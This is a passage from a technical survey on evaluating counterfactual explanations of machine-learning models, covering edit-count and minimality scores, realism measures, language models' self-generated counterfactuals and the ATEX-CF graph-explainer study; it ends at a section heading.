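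Pruning can also miss edits that can only be removed together. Suppose edit a flips the prediction on its own, adding just b or just c blocks the flip, and adding both restores it. If b and c don't flip the prediction without a, removing any single edit from {a, b, c} undoes the flip, even though removing b and c together would preserve it.

To catch such cases, one can test every subset of the edits. Villia and colleagues do this with a score they call minimality, the share of subsets that leave the prediction unchanged. The full set flips the prediction by definition, so leave it out. An explanation with k edits then has 2ᵏ − 1 subsets, including the empty one, and

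minimality ratio = (subsets that leave the prediction unchanged) / (2ᵏ − 1)

For {a, b} in the guarantor example, the proper subsets are the empty set, {a} and {b}. None of them flips the prediction, so the ratio is 1, even though {c} would be a smaller explanation. For {a, b, c}, three of the seven proper subsets leave the prediction unchanged, so the ratio is 0.43.

Any explanation with a single edit has a ratio of 1, because its only smaller subset is empty and an empty set of edits changes nothing. An explainer that returns only single edits therefore scores 1 automatically. But Villia and colleagues report 0.500 for CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles, where its explanations contain exactly one edit on average. Counting the full set as a subset would produce 0.5, but then D4Explainer could not have scored 0.904 on the same dataset with an average of 1.33 edits. The paper doesn't explain the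 value, so its ratios for node classification call for some caution.

A ratio just below 1 can also mislead. An explanation might have 20 edits, of which five are necessary and 15 do nothing. A subset flips the prediction only if it contains all five necessary edits, and about one subset in 32 does. The ratio is 0.97, although three quarters of the edits are useless. With one necessary edit and 19 useless ones, it would be about 0.5. The ratio also takes a lot of computation, since 20 edits have more than a million subsets. When the ratio is below 1, the number of edits that pruning removes is easier to interpret.

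### Averages that leave out the failures

When an explainer fails to flip a prediction, it has produced no counterfactual, so there are no edits to count. Villia and colleagues and Panagiotou and Ntoutsi therefore average the edit count only over successful flips. As a result, an explainer can get a better average by failing on difficult inputs.

Suppose explainer A flips 14 of 100 predictions with an average of 1.2 edits, and explainer B flips 90 with an average of 2.0. By average edit count, A looks better. But suppose that A needed one edit for 11 of its successes and two for the other three, while B needed one edit for 40, two for 20, three for 20 and four for 10. These numbers match the averages, and they give the following totals:

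| Edit budget | Predictions flipped by A | Predictions flipped by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 40 |
| 2 | 14 | 60 |
| 3 | 14 | 80 |
| 4 | 14 | 90 |

B flips more predictions at every budget. Its average edit count is higher because it includes many inputs that A could not flip. B may need fewer edits than A on the 14 inputs where A succeeds. If B flipped 13 of them with one edit and the last with two, its average on them would be 1.07, compared with 1.21 for A.

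The averages would also be the same if B needed exactly two edits for each of its 90 successes. Then, with a budget of one edit, A would flip 11 predictions and B would flip none. A flip rate and an average number of edits are not enough to tell these cases apart.

Reporting the flip rate at each budget solves the problem. Bajaj and colleagues do something similar with the confidence drop, comparing explainers only at equal levels of sparsity, because deleting more edges tends to increase the drop. (ATEX-CF's default budget of five edits fixes only one point on such a curve.)

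One can also compare edit counts only on the inputs whose predictions both explainers flip. This is fair to both, but it leaves out the hard inputs and may leave few to compare. On Cora, Villia and colleagues report that the explainer CF² flipped the predictions for 4.2% of papers with an average of 1.20 edits, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped all of them with an average of 2.73. The comparison would therefore cover only that 4.2%.

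CF² also does worse than a simple search. Villia and colleagues included a baseline that tries combinations of up to two added and two deleted edges until the prediction flips. On graphs made from Twitter posts, CF² flipped 1% of the predictions with 1.6 edits on average, while the baseline flipped 44% with 1.42. The baseline also flipped more predictions with fewer edits on their other two real datasets for graph classification. It took about a minute per Twitter graph, compared with half a second for CF², and it can add edges, whereas CF² can only delete them. Even so, CF²'s small explanations mostly reflected how rarely it succeeded.

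### Why prefer few edits?

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi give two practical reasons for keeping edits few. Explanations with few features are easier to understand, and small changes are more realistic to carry out. (A later section covers whether people actually prefer few edits.) A third reason is that fewer edits make it easier to tell which features mattered to the model. If an explanation flips the prediction by changing ten features, the reader can't tell which of them mattered, but if it changes only one, the reader knows that change was enough with everything else held fixed.

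The main objection is that features rarely change alone. Someone who gains ten years of work experience also gets ten years older, and someone whose income doubles will probably save more. An explanation that changes only one of these may describe a person who could not exist. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, raises the related concern that tests that change one concept at a time miss cases where the model responds to a combination. The study uses real records from existing datasets as its counterfactuals, so several features can differ at once.

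*FlowCF* includes an image example that illustrates both sides of the argument. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi described celebrity faces by six adjustable attributes, including hair, age and gender, and used each explainer to find edits that would make a classifier label a blonde woman as male. FlowCF changed only the gender attribute. TABCF also turned the hair black, and REVISE and CCHVAE made the face look older. Blond hair is rare among the men in this dataset and most of the men are older, so the extra changes follow correlations in the data.

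Panagiotou and Ntoutsi count the extra changes as a fault, and they are right if the goal is to find out what the classifier responds to. Changing gender alone flipped the prediction, so the hair colour didn't need to change. But changing only gender produces a blond man, an unusual face in that dataset. This explanation scores better on edit count but might not score better on realism.

### Language models that write their own counterfactuals

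A language model can write a counterfactual for its own prediction. If it predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor can ask which changes to the case would reverse that prediction, and the model might output a lower blood pressure. The doctor can then give the model the edited case and see whether the prediction changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models this way. They built three small datasets that contain every combination of values for two to four features. The income dataset, for example, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. The model predicts whether each one earns more than $50,000.

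Mayne and colleagues collected the model's prediction for every combination, so they could look up the closest input with a different prediction. This is a rare case where the best counterfactual under a given distance is known, and it comes from the model's own behaviour rather than a pattern someone chose in advance.

They scored counterfactuals by Gower's distance rather than by the number of edits. This measure divides each numerical change by the feature's range and averages over the features, so its largest possible value is 1. The excess distance is how much farther the model's counterfactual is from the original than the closest possible counterfactual. They tested each counterfactual in a new context window that did not include the model's earlier answer.

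When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that flipped their prediction, but they changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked how a house would have to differ to cost more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.89% of the answers made the smallest possible change that would flip the prediction.

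Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would work and told them how its size would be measured. The average flip rate on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The share of answers that made the smallest possible change rose, but only to 14.9%. For o3, the average excess distance fell to 0.02 or less on every dataset, but this average covers only the roughly 40% of its answers that worked and excludes the edits that were too small.

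The failures do not seem to come from misjudging distance, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions were not the main cause either. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models don't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never checked whether the edit would change its own answer. Telling it to check raised its flip rate on the house data only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

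Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got better results with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to make minimal edits to film reviews and to short passages that may or may not support a given statement. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On the film reviews, the Llama models' average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest to 89% for the largest.

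These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link with general ability. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gains in the newer study came below that size. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not look up the smallest possible edit to a review. They measured closeness as 1 minus the ratio of edit distance to the length of the longer text. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model flipped 94% of its predictions on the reviews with an average closeness of 0.78, so it changed roughly a fifth of the text when much smaller edits might have been enough.

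One of their prompts had the model list the words behind its prediction and then change only a minimal set of them. For the largest Qwen model, this raised closeness on the reviews to 0.89 and lowered the flip rate to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful, meaning that they flip the prediction less often. Their full results are more mixed, since the prompt beat the basic one on flip rate in 11 of 20 comparisons but did worse on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models.

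In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let a language model revise its counterfactual repeatedly, with feedback on the classifier's confidence and on which words influenced the prediction most. This balanced flips and edit size better than three existing methods did. The feedback provides much of the information that Mayne and colleagues left to the model's knowledge of itself.

Training may improve that knowledge too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes prompts, records whether the model's answer changes, and uses the results to train models to predict their own behaviour. Both trained models also did substantially better than the original on a different kind of test, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change the answer. Mayne and colleagues had left open whether poor self-prediction was a fundamental limit of language models, and this result suggests that a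 lack of training is at least part of the problem.

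## Measuring whether the edited input is realistic

Some edited inputs are obviously unrealistic, such as the student with a grade average of −1.6, but most are harder to judge. Ideally, an evaluator would calculate how probable the edited input is under the process that produced the real data. Nobody knows that process for loan applicants or citation networks, so researchers use substitutes based on a sample of real examples or on hand-written rules. The choice of substitute can change which explainer's edits are rated more realistic.

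### Distance and local density

The simplest proxy for realism is the average distance from the edited input to its nearest training examples. *NICE* (Brughmans and Martens, 2021) uses the five nearest examples, while *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the closest 10% of the examples in the new class.

An edited input can be close to real records and still be unrealistic. A 17-year-old with a doctorate differs from many real 17-year-olds in only one feature, so this record may be closer to them than two real adults are to each other. Measuring distance also gives a poor score to a real applicant with an unusually high income, because few other applicants are nearby.

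The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for the fact that some regions of the data are naturally sparse. It compares the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

1. For a point a and each of its k nearest neighbours b, take the larger of two distances: from a to b, and from b to b's own k-th nearest neighbour. This is the reachability distance.
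2. Average the reachability distances for a and take the inverse, which gives the density around a.
3. Divide the average density around the neighbours by the density around a.

If the average reachability distance is 6 for the edited input and 2 for each of its neighbours, the LOF is 3. A value near 1 means that the data around the input is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

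The local outlier factor (LOF) depends on which points can be neighbours. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) computes it among the counterfactuals themselves. An explainer that gave everyone nearly the same impossible record would then score well, because those records would form a dense cluster.

Bilkhoo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each counterfactual with real examples of the new class. However, they record only +1 for a normal point and −1 for an outlier, so a borderline outlier counts the same as an absurd one. An average of 0.38 on their scale means that 69% of the counterfactuals were classed as normal.

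### Density models and autoencoders

A density model learns from examples to assign a probability density to any possible input. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 explainers on 18 datasets, use a type called a masked autoregressive flow. It puts the features in a fixed order and estimates how likely each value is given the earlier ones. The log-likelihood of an input x with d features is then

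log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

This can detect the 17-year-old with a doctorate. Each value is common enough on its own, but a doctorate is extremely unlikely at age 17, so one term in the sum is very low. Furman and colleagues fit the flow to examples grouped by the classifier's predicted class, so they compare an edited input with inputs that the classifier already places in the new class.

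In high dimensions, the input with the highest density can be unlike any real example. Suppose the data have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every feature is exactly 0, but nearly all real examples lie about 10 units from that point, and their log-likelihood is about 50 lower on average. An explainer that only maximised log-likelihood would therefore push every input towards an unrealistic point.

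Log-likelihoods also depend on the units of the features, so they are comparable only within one dataset. An explainer may have an advantage if it uses the same kind of model as the evaluator. For example, PPCEF, which has one of the highest log-likelihoods in the CEL benchmark, uses a flow to guide its search.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an input into fewer numbers and then rebuild the input from them. If it is trained on real data, it should rebuild inputs more accurately when they resemble that data, so evaluators can use its reconstruction error to measure how realistic an edited input is.

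Brughmans and Martens compared eight explainers on ten datasets using reconstruction error and distance to the five nearest neighbours. One of them, SEDC, replaces feature values with the mean or the most common value in the data. For random forest classifiers, SEDC had the lowest reconstruction error on 32.6% of inputs, more than any other explainer, but the smallest neighbour distance on only 5.6%. This is probably because a record full of averages is easy to reconstruct, even if no real person has average values for so many features at once.

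### Explicit rules

Some unrealistic changes are easier to describe than to detect statistically. Markou and colleagues write down rules and report the share of counterfactuals that satisfy them. For census data they use two versions:

- Age cannot fall.
- If education rises, age must rise too, and if education stays the same, age cannot fall.

Rules like these need no density estimate, and anyone can check them, but they catch only problems that someone thought to write a rule for. Brughmans and Martens give the example of a loan applicant whose counterfactual requires her to wait until she is 140, which satisfies both versions.

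The second version also fails to limit age when education falls, so it would accept a counterfactual in which someone loses a degree and becomes ten years younger. Nor does it require enough time to pass when education rises, so someone could go from leaving school to holding a doctorate within a year.

Markou and colleagues add softer constraints derived from the data. Before training their explainer, they run an algorithm that tests which features are statistically independent and draws a graph of possible causes. Training then penalizes the explainer if features that are unconnected in the graph vary together, or if connected features don't. This method requires less expert knowledge, but errors in the graph also make its standard of realism wrong.

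### Text and images

For text, evaluators often measure fluency, using a language model to compute how probable each word is given the words before it. The calculation is the same as for a density model, with words in place of features. It favors common phrasing, so a bland sentence can score higher than a vivid one that a real critic wrote. A perfectly fluent sentence can also describe something impossible.

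For images, a common score is the Fréchet inception distance. A separate image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the mean and spread of those numbers for edited and real pictures. Because it scores a whole set of pictures, a few absurd ones can go unnoticed. (A later section discusses what it means for an explanation when the realism comes from a model other than the one explained.)

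### Do the measures agree?

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested whether different measures of plausibility agree on images. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained six network designs on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, then ran five explainers on 100 images, asking each explainer to change each image to every other class. For a picture of a 7, the explainer had to produce a 0, a 1, a 2 and so on.

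They compared three measures:

- **IM1** uses one autoencoder for each class. It divides the reconstruction error of the new class's autoencoder by that of the old class's, so lower is better.
- **Structural similarity** is the average similarity between the edited image and training images of the new class. Kareem and colleagues call this score "implausibility", although higher is better.
- **Moran's I**, which they propose as a new check, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar brightness.

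Moran's I comes from geography. For an image with n pixels, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̄ is the mean,

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. A value near 1 means that light and dark pixels form large patches, and a value near 0 means that they look randomly arranged. A checkerboard of single pixels also scores close to 0 because half of each pixel's neighbours match it.

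In one example, the original image of a 7 had a Moran's I of 0.72. Four explainers edited it toward a 3, and three of the results scored between 0.69 and 0.73. The fourth, from alibi-Proto-CF, scored 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard patch in one corner.

Moran's I requires no training data and no second network. But it does not measure whether an image shows a digit, since a picture that is black on the left and white on the right would score close to 1. Kareem and colleagues present it as a way to filter out certain kinds of implausible image, which is a reasonable use.

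They computed rank correlations over 22,877 edited images for MNIST and 12,353 for CIFAR-10:

| Measures compared | If they agreed perfectly | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and structural similarity | −1 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Moran's I and structural similarity | 1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

IM1 and structural similarity are almost unrelated, and Moran's I agrees with structural similarity only weakly, so the choice of measure changes which explainer looks best. On MNIST, alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 (1.08, against 1.60 to 3.46 for the others) but the worst structural similarity (0.14, against at least 0.50) and the worst Moran's I (0.50, against at least 0.68). Its IM1 result is unsurprising, because IM1 is built from autoencoders and alibi-Proto-CF includes an autoencoder's reconstruction error in what it minimises.

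These averages include only counterfactuals that reached the requested class, which creates the same problem as averaging edit counts over successes. PIECE, for example, reached the requested class on only 27% of its attempts on MNIST. It turned 57% of 4s into 9s but only 9% of 7s into 6s. Its average realism score therefore gives too much weight to pairs of digits that already look alike.

Measures of realism can also disagree on tabular data. Bilkhoo and colleagues compared two methods on a neural network that classifies districts in a California housing dataset. MinDist returns the closest input with a different prediction, and ECCCo is designed to find realistic counterfactuals. The average distance from the counterfactuals to the closest real examples was almost the same, at 0.21 for MinDist and 0.20 for ECCCo. But about 69% of MinDist's counterfactuals passed a local outlier factor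 check, compared with about 20% of ECCCo's.

Kareem and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of plausibility and that one measure is not enough. They may be right, but the correlations would also be low if some of the measures were bad. Deciding between these possibilities requires an outside standard, such as human ratings of realism, which a later section covers.

### The graph score in ATEX-CF

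Zhang and colleagues base their plausibility score for graphs on changes in each node's degree and clustering coefficient. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other.

They add up the changes over the nodes in the part of the graph being edited:

L = 1.5 · Σ |new degree − old degree| / (1 + old degree) + Σ |new clustering − old clustering|

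and convert the total into a score:

plausibility = 2 / (1 + e^L)

An unchanged graph has L = 0 and a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as L grows. Zhang and colleagues report the average score over successful counterfactuals. They also include L in the sum that their explainer, ATEX-CF, minimises, so ATEX-CF optimises the measure they use to judge it.

Suppose Alice, who has 3 connections and needs a fourth, connects to a stranger who also has 3, and no clustering coefficient changes. Each of them goes from 3 connections to 4, a relative change of 1/4. The two changes add up to 0.5, so L is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the score is about 0.64.

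If Alice instead adds five connections to five such strangers, her own degree changes by 5/4 and each stranger's by 1/4. The total is 2.5, which gives L = 3.75 and a score of about 0.05. Two more cases are worth working out:

| Edit | L | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Alice to a stranger with 3 connections | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Connect Alice to five strangers with 3 connections each | 3.75 | 0.05 |
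| Connect Alice to a billionaire with 50 connections | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Connect Alice to a friend of a friend with 3 connections | 1.42 | 0.39 |

The billionaire gets a better score than the peer because one more connection is a small relative change for someone who already has 50. The score does not use income, which is what made this link implausible in Zhang and colleagues' own example.

In the last row, Alice, her friend and the friend of her friend each start with 3 connections and a clustering coefficient of 0. The new edge closes a triangle, which raises the coefficient to 1/6 for Alice and her new contact and to 1/3 for the friend they share. Together, these increases add 0.67 to L. This link therefore gets a lower score than a link to a complete stranger, even though people often meet through mutual friends.

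**The score partly repeats the edit count.** Most edits add to L, so explanations with more edits tend to have lower plausibility. An explainer that makes few edits is then rewarded twice, for its edit count and for its realism. One exception is when Alice swaps one of her connections for another. Her own degree stays at 3, so only the person she drops and the person she gains add to L. If both of them had 3 connections, these two edits add as much to L as a single addition.

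How much an edit reduces plausibility also depends on how well connected the nodes are. Zhang and colleagues tested two adversarial attack methods that always made five edits, nearly all of them additions. The average plausibility of these edits was 0.10 and 0.13 on Cora but 0.58 and 0.62 on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network.

Average degree can account for most of this gap. Papers have about 4 links on average in Cora and about 14 in ogbn-arxiv. If an average paper gains links to five other average papers and clustering stays the same, the formula gives about 0.09 for Cora and 0.54 for ogbn-arxiv. The same attack therefore looks several times more realistic in the denser network, although the calculation doesn't use any information about the papers' subjects.

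**The score measures how far the edited graph departs from the original, not how close it is to real graphs.** Suppose almost every node in a network has 4 connections and none has 2. For a node with 3, gaining a connection gives it the most common degree, while losing one gives it a degree that no node in the network has. The penalty for that node is 1/4 in both cases. The formula doesn't use the degrees of other nodes or other graphs, so it can't distinguish between the two changes. An unedited graph gets a perfect score even if it is unrealistic.

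Kareem and colleagues had a similar problem with a variant of their measure, the difference in Moran's I between the original image and the edited one. Of the five explainers, alibi-CF did best on this variant for both datasets. They attribute its MNIST result to edits so small that the images hardly changed, and they point out that this doesn't make the images more plausible. They recommend using the Moran's I of the edited image instead.

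Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score may only partly address the risk of unrealistic graphs. It does not account for domain-specific rules, such as the rule that a paper cannot cite one published later. They suggest that pruning helps, but pruning only tests whether an edit is necessary, so it will keep an impossible citation if that citation flips the prediction.

L would be easy to replace, and Zhang and colleagues say it can include other constraints. For a citation network, one could add a large penalty whenever a new edge runs from an older paper to a newer one, or compare the nodes' new degrees with the degree distribution of the real network. The scores that Zhang and colleagues published include neither the penalty nor the degree comparison.

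### Realism can require more edits

A counterfactual that edits one feature may need further edits to be realistic, because features rarely change alone. Suppose that raising the number of bedrooms in a 60-square-metre flat from two to six flips a model's price prediction. Hardly any flat that size has six bedrooms, so a realistic counterfactual would also have to change the floor area.

Brughmans and Martens measured this trade-off with several versions of their explainer, NICE. It first finds the nearest training example that the classifier correctly places in the other class. NICE can use this real record as the counterfactual, or it can start from the original input and copy over one feature value at a time from the record until the prediction flips. The sparsity version copies the value that changes the prediction most at each step. The plausibility version also takes the autoencoder's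 reconstruction error into account.

Every version always finds a counterfactual, because copying all the values ends at the real record. This makes the comparison between them fairer than one between explainers with different flip rates. For each input, Brughmans and Martens ranked all eight explainers in their study from 1 (best) to 8. These are the average ranks for random forests:

| Version of NICE | Few features changed | Distance to five nearest examples | Reconstruction error |
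|---|---|---|---|
| Real training record | 6.01 | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility version | 4.10 | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Sparsity version | 2.07 | 4.77 | 4.49 |

The sparsity version ranks almost four places better than the real record on sparsity, but more than two places worse on neighbour distance. The results for neural networks were similar. The gap in neighbour distance may be exaggerated, since a real training record can count itself among its five nearest examples, at a distance of 0. However, the sparsity version also did worse than the plausibility version, which does not get this benefit.

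Brughmans and Martens also tested realism more indirectly, by checking how often a counterfactual for the random forest flipped the prediction of a neural network trained on the same data. The share was 69% for real records, 53% for the plausibility version and 39% for the sparsity version. They reason that models are less likely to disagree where data are plentiful. The test is useful if a bank might replace its model before an applicant returns. It is weaker as a measure of realism, because a realistic input can also expose a peculiarity of one model.

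Furman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared explainers for individual inputs. DiCE changed the smallest share of features, but its counterfactuals had a lower log-likelihood than those from PPCEF and CCHVAE.

But *FCx* reports a contrary result. On Folktables, a set of American census records, a version of DiCE changed 1.5 features on average and had a local outlier factor of 1.04 with no outliers. An explainer called FACE changed 5.2 features and did no better, with a factor of 1.06 and no outliers. The results may differ because Markou and colleagues compare counterfactuals with one another, while Furman and colleagues compare them with real data.

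*CONFEX* shows a tradeoff between realism and distance from the original input, rather than number of edits. Its explainer looks for the closest input for which the model's prediction is both different and reliable, judging reliability by how well the model does on nearby held-out examples. A setting called the bandwidth controls what counts as nearby. When Bilkhoo and colleagues reduced the bandwidth from 0.45 to 0.05 on the California data, the average distance from the original rose from 0.04 to 0.21, and the share of counterfactuals that passed the local outlier test rose from 71% to 86%.

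A larger change does not guarantee more realism, though. With the smallest bandwidth and a much stricter reliability requirement, the average distance rose to 1.39 and every counterfactual failed the test. The researchers suspect that the explainer had settled on unusual examples in the held-out data.

The ATEX-CF score is poorly suited to detecting this trade-off because an extra edge that made the graph more typical would usually increase L and so lower the plausibility score. If a study using this score finds that the explanations with the fewest edits are also the most plausible, the formula may be the reason.

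### Plausible and actionable changes

A change is actionable if the person concerned could bring it about. Many plausible changes are not actionable. For example, a 50-year-old applicant might get the loan if she were 35, and many 35-year-olds fit that edited profile, but she cannot become younger. Similarly, a real training record is always plausible because it describes an actual person, but someone else may be unable to make the changes needed to match it.

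A density model can also give a low score to a counterfactual that is possible. An 80-year-old could enrol in a first degree while working full time, but the model would give this a low score because hardly anyone in the data has done so.

Markou and colleagues' results on Folktables show that a method can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. FACE produced no outliers, but only 4% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age cannot fall. Their own explainer, trained to follow this rule, obeyed it in 91% of cases but produced 80 outliers. The results can differ this much because the local outlier factor measures only where the counterfactual ends up, while the age rule also depends on the person's original age.

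Some features can never change. Markou and colleagues hold race fixed by keeping it out of the part of the input that their explainer modifies and then restoring the original value. A graph's edges may also be fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a citation between two papers may be implausible after publication, and they let users give additions a higher weight than deletions. On Cora, with the total weight of edits limited to 20, giving each addition a weight of 21 ruled additions out, and the flip rate fell from 70% to 42%.

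The average plausibility score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.62, when they removed the edits that they had described as potentially implausible. This is further evidence that the score does not capture what is realistic in a citation network. (Deleting a citation from a published paper is no more feasible than adding one, so no counterfactual for Cora is really advice to the paper's authors.)

Whether a counterfactual needs to be actionable depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants a loan has no use for an explanation that changes her race. But if changing only her race would flip the decision, an auditor needs to know that, and couldn't learn it from an explainer that holds race fixed.

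## The three scores used together: the ATEX-CF study

Zhang and colleagues use flip rate, edit count and plausibility together, and explain why they think these scores don't need a ground-truth explanation. They list the five pitfalls that Faber and colleagues found in comparisons with planted motifs. They accept that these are real problems when an evaluator compares the part of a graph highlighted by a method with a fixed motif, but conclude that the pitfalls "do not apply to our setting". Their reason is that they never assume a correct substructure.

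*GNNInterpreter* (2022) had made much the same argument about a different kind of explanation. It generates a graph to represent the features a network uses to recognize a whole class, and scores that graph by the probability the network gives to the class. The paper argues that redundant evidence can't distort this score because there is no ground truth to match. But it also accepts that a network may use several different features to recognize one class, and suggests generating several explanations.

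*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which Zhang and colleagues cite for these pitfalls, takes the opposite approach. It keeps ground-truth explanations and introduces ShapeGGen, a synthetic graph generator meant to avoid redundant and trivial explanations.

Zhang and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. No one seems to have published a reply to their argument. Villia and colleagues describe ATEX-CF in their comparison but do not test it.

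### How ATEX-CF finds an explanation

Research on adversarial attacks has produced fast ways to find a few edges that make a GNN misclassify a node. Attackers mostly add edges, while counterfactual explainers mostly delete them. ATEX-CF uses an attack to suggest additions and then searches over additions and deletions together:

1. It lists the candidates. Existing edges near the node are candidates for deletion (within three steps of the node, for a two-layer network). An attack called GOttack suggests additions, choosing nodes whose position in the graph, such as the centre of a star, tends to make them influential.
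2. It gives every candidate a number between −1 and 1, starting at 0. A number above 0.5 means adding the edge, and one below −0.5 means deleting it. If more than five candidates pass these thresholds, only the five with the largest absolute values count.
3. It runs the network on the edited graph and adjusts the numbers to reduce a weighted sum, for up to 200 rounds. It stops early if the prediction has flipped and the number of edits has settled.
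4. It prunes the edits that the flip doesn't need.

The weighted sum is

1.5 · (prediction term) + 0.5 · (edit count) + 0.5 · L

The prediction term pushes the network away from its original class and becomes zero once the prediction flips. L is the sum of the degree and clustering changes, which Zhang and colleagues also use to compute the plausibility score.

For paper 1978 in Cora, the final explanation deletes the link to paper 1306 and adds a link to paper 190. Pruning had removed several other edits.

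The pruning step checks each edit once, from the least to the most important. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as irreducible, but a single pass does not guarantee that. An edit that is necessary when the algorithm checks it may become unnecessary after the algorithm undoes a later one.

The ATEX-CF paper also gives a theoretical argument for allowing additions. In its simplified model, a node's score for its current class is a constant plus a contribution from each neighbour, and the network predicts that class as long as the score is positive. Suppose the constant is 0.1 and the node has four neighbours of the same class, each contributing 0.5, for a score of 2.1. Deleting the links to all four still leaves 0.1, so no set of deletions flips the prediction. But if each added link to a node of another class lowers the score by 0.8, three additions bring it to −0.3 and flip the prediction.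 In general, if the score is m and each addition lowers it by at least γ, flipping the prediction takes at most m/γ additions, rounded up.

Real GNNs are more complex than this model. In a GCN, for instance, adding an edge also changes the weights of the existing edges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, but argue that the networks they tested still behave consistently with the model.

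Their evidence that attacks and explanations pick out similar edges is weaker. They wanted to compare the edges that GOttack adds with a counterfactual explanation of the original graph. Since most counterfactual explainers cannot add edges, they instead used GNNExplainer's factual explanation of the attacked graph. One measure of similarity was 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.39 for failed ones. However, a good factual explanation of the attacked graph should include the edges that caused the new prediction, so we would expect this pattern even if the added edges had nothing in common with counterfactual explanations of the original graph.

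### Results on six datasets

Zhang and colleagues used three synthetic datasets (BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and the loan data) and three real ones (the citation networks Cora and ogbn-arxiv, and Chameleon). In Chameleon, linked nodes often belong to different classes.

The ATEX-CF study compared its method with nine others. Five are counterfactual explainers: CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and NSEG, which only delete edges, and INDUCE and C2Explainer, which can also add them. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are factual explainers, which the researchers adapted by deleting the highest-ranked edges until the prediction flipped. The last two, Nettack and GOttack, are adversarial attacks. Every method could make up to five edits.

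These are some of the results for a GCN on Cora:

| Method | Flip rate | Confidence drop | Edges added | Edges deleted | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX-CF | 72% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| C2Explainer | 61% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 49% | 0.11 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| CF² | 40% | 0.08 | 0 | 2.66 | 0.61 |
| Nettack | 53% | 0.15 | 3.86 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| GOttack | 53% | 0.15 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

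ATEX-CF makes 1.63 edits on average, compared with 1.70 for CF-GNNExplainer and 5.00 for each of the two attacks. It is best on all three scores. Its closest competitor is C2Explainer, the other strong method that can add edges.

The flip rates on the six datasets show how much the size of the lead varies:

| Dataset | ATEX-CF | Best other method | ATEX-CF's average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 83% | 73% (PGExplainer) | 1.24 |
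| Tree-Cycles | 58% | 74% (C2Explainer) | 1.29 |
| Loan data | 68% | 45% (CF-GNNExplainer) | 1.27 |
| Cora | 72% | 61% (C2Explainer) | 1.63 |
| Chameleon | 84% | 52% (GOttack) | 1.64 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 90% | 88% (C2Explainer) | 1.20 |

On Tree-Cycles, C2Explainer flips more predictions than ATEX-CF, but it needs 3.09 edits on average and its plausibility is only 0.14, compared with 0.64 for ATEX-CF. On ogbn-arxiv, the two methods are close on all three scores. C2Explainer averages 1.62 edits there, and its plausibility is 0.70, compared with 0.73 for ATEX-CF.

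C2Explainer flipped none of the predictions on the loan data, which looks wrong because the dataset comes from the paper that introduced C2Explainer. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result. According to Villia and colleagues, C2Explainer only adds edges from a larger graph defined in advance, so an unsuitable graph could be part of the reason.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the ten methods on flip rate, confidence drop, edit count, plausibility and running time, and averaged the ranks. ATEX-CF came first in 20 of the 30 combinations of dataset and measure and had the best average rank, 2.40. CF-GNNExplainer was second with 4.67. I would not put much weight on this average, because running time counts as much as flip rate. PGExplainer, for example, has the worst average rank for flip rate but comes third overall because it is the fastest.

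### What accounts for the lead

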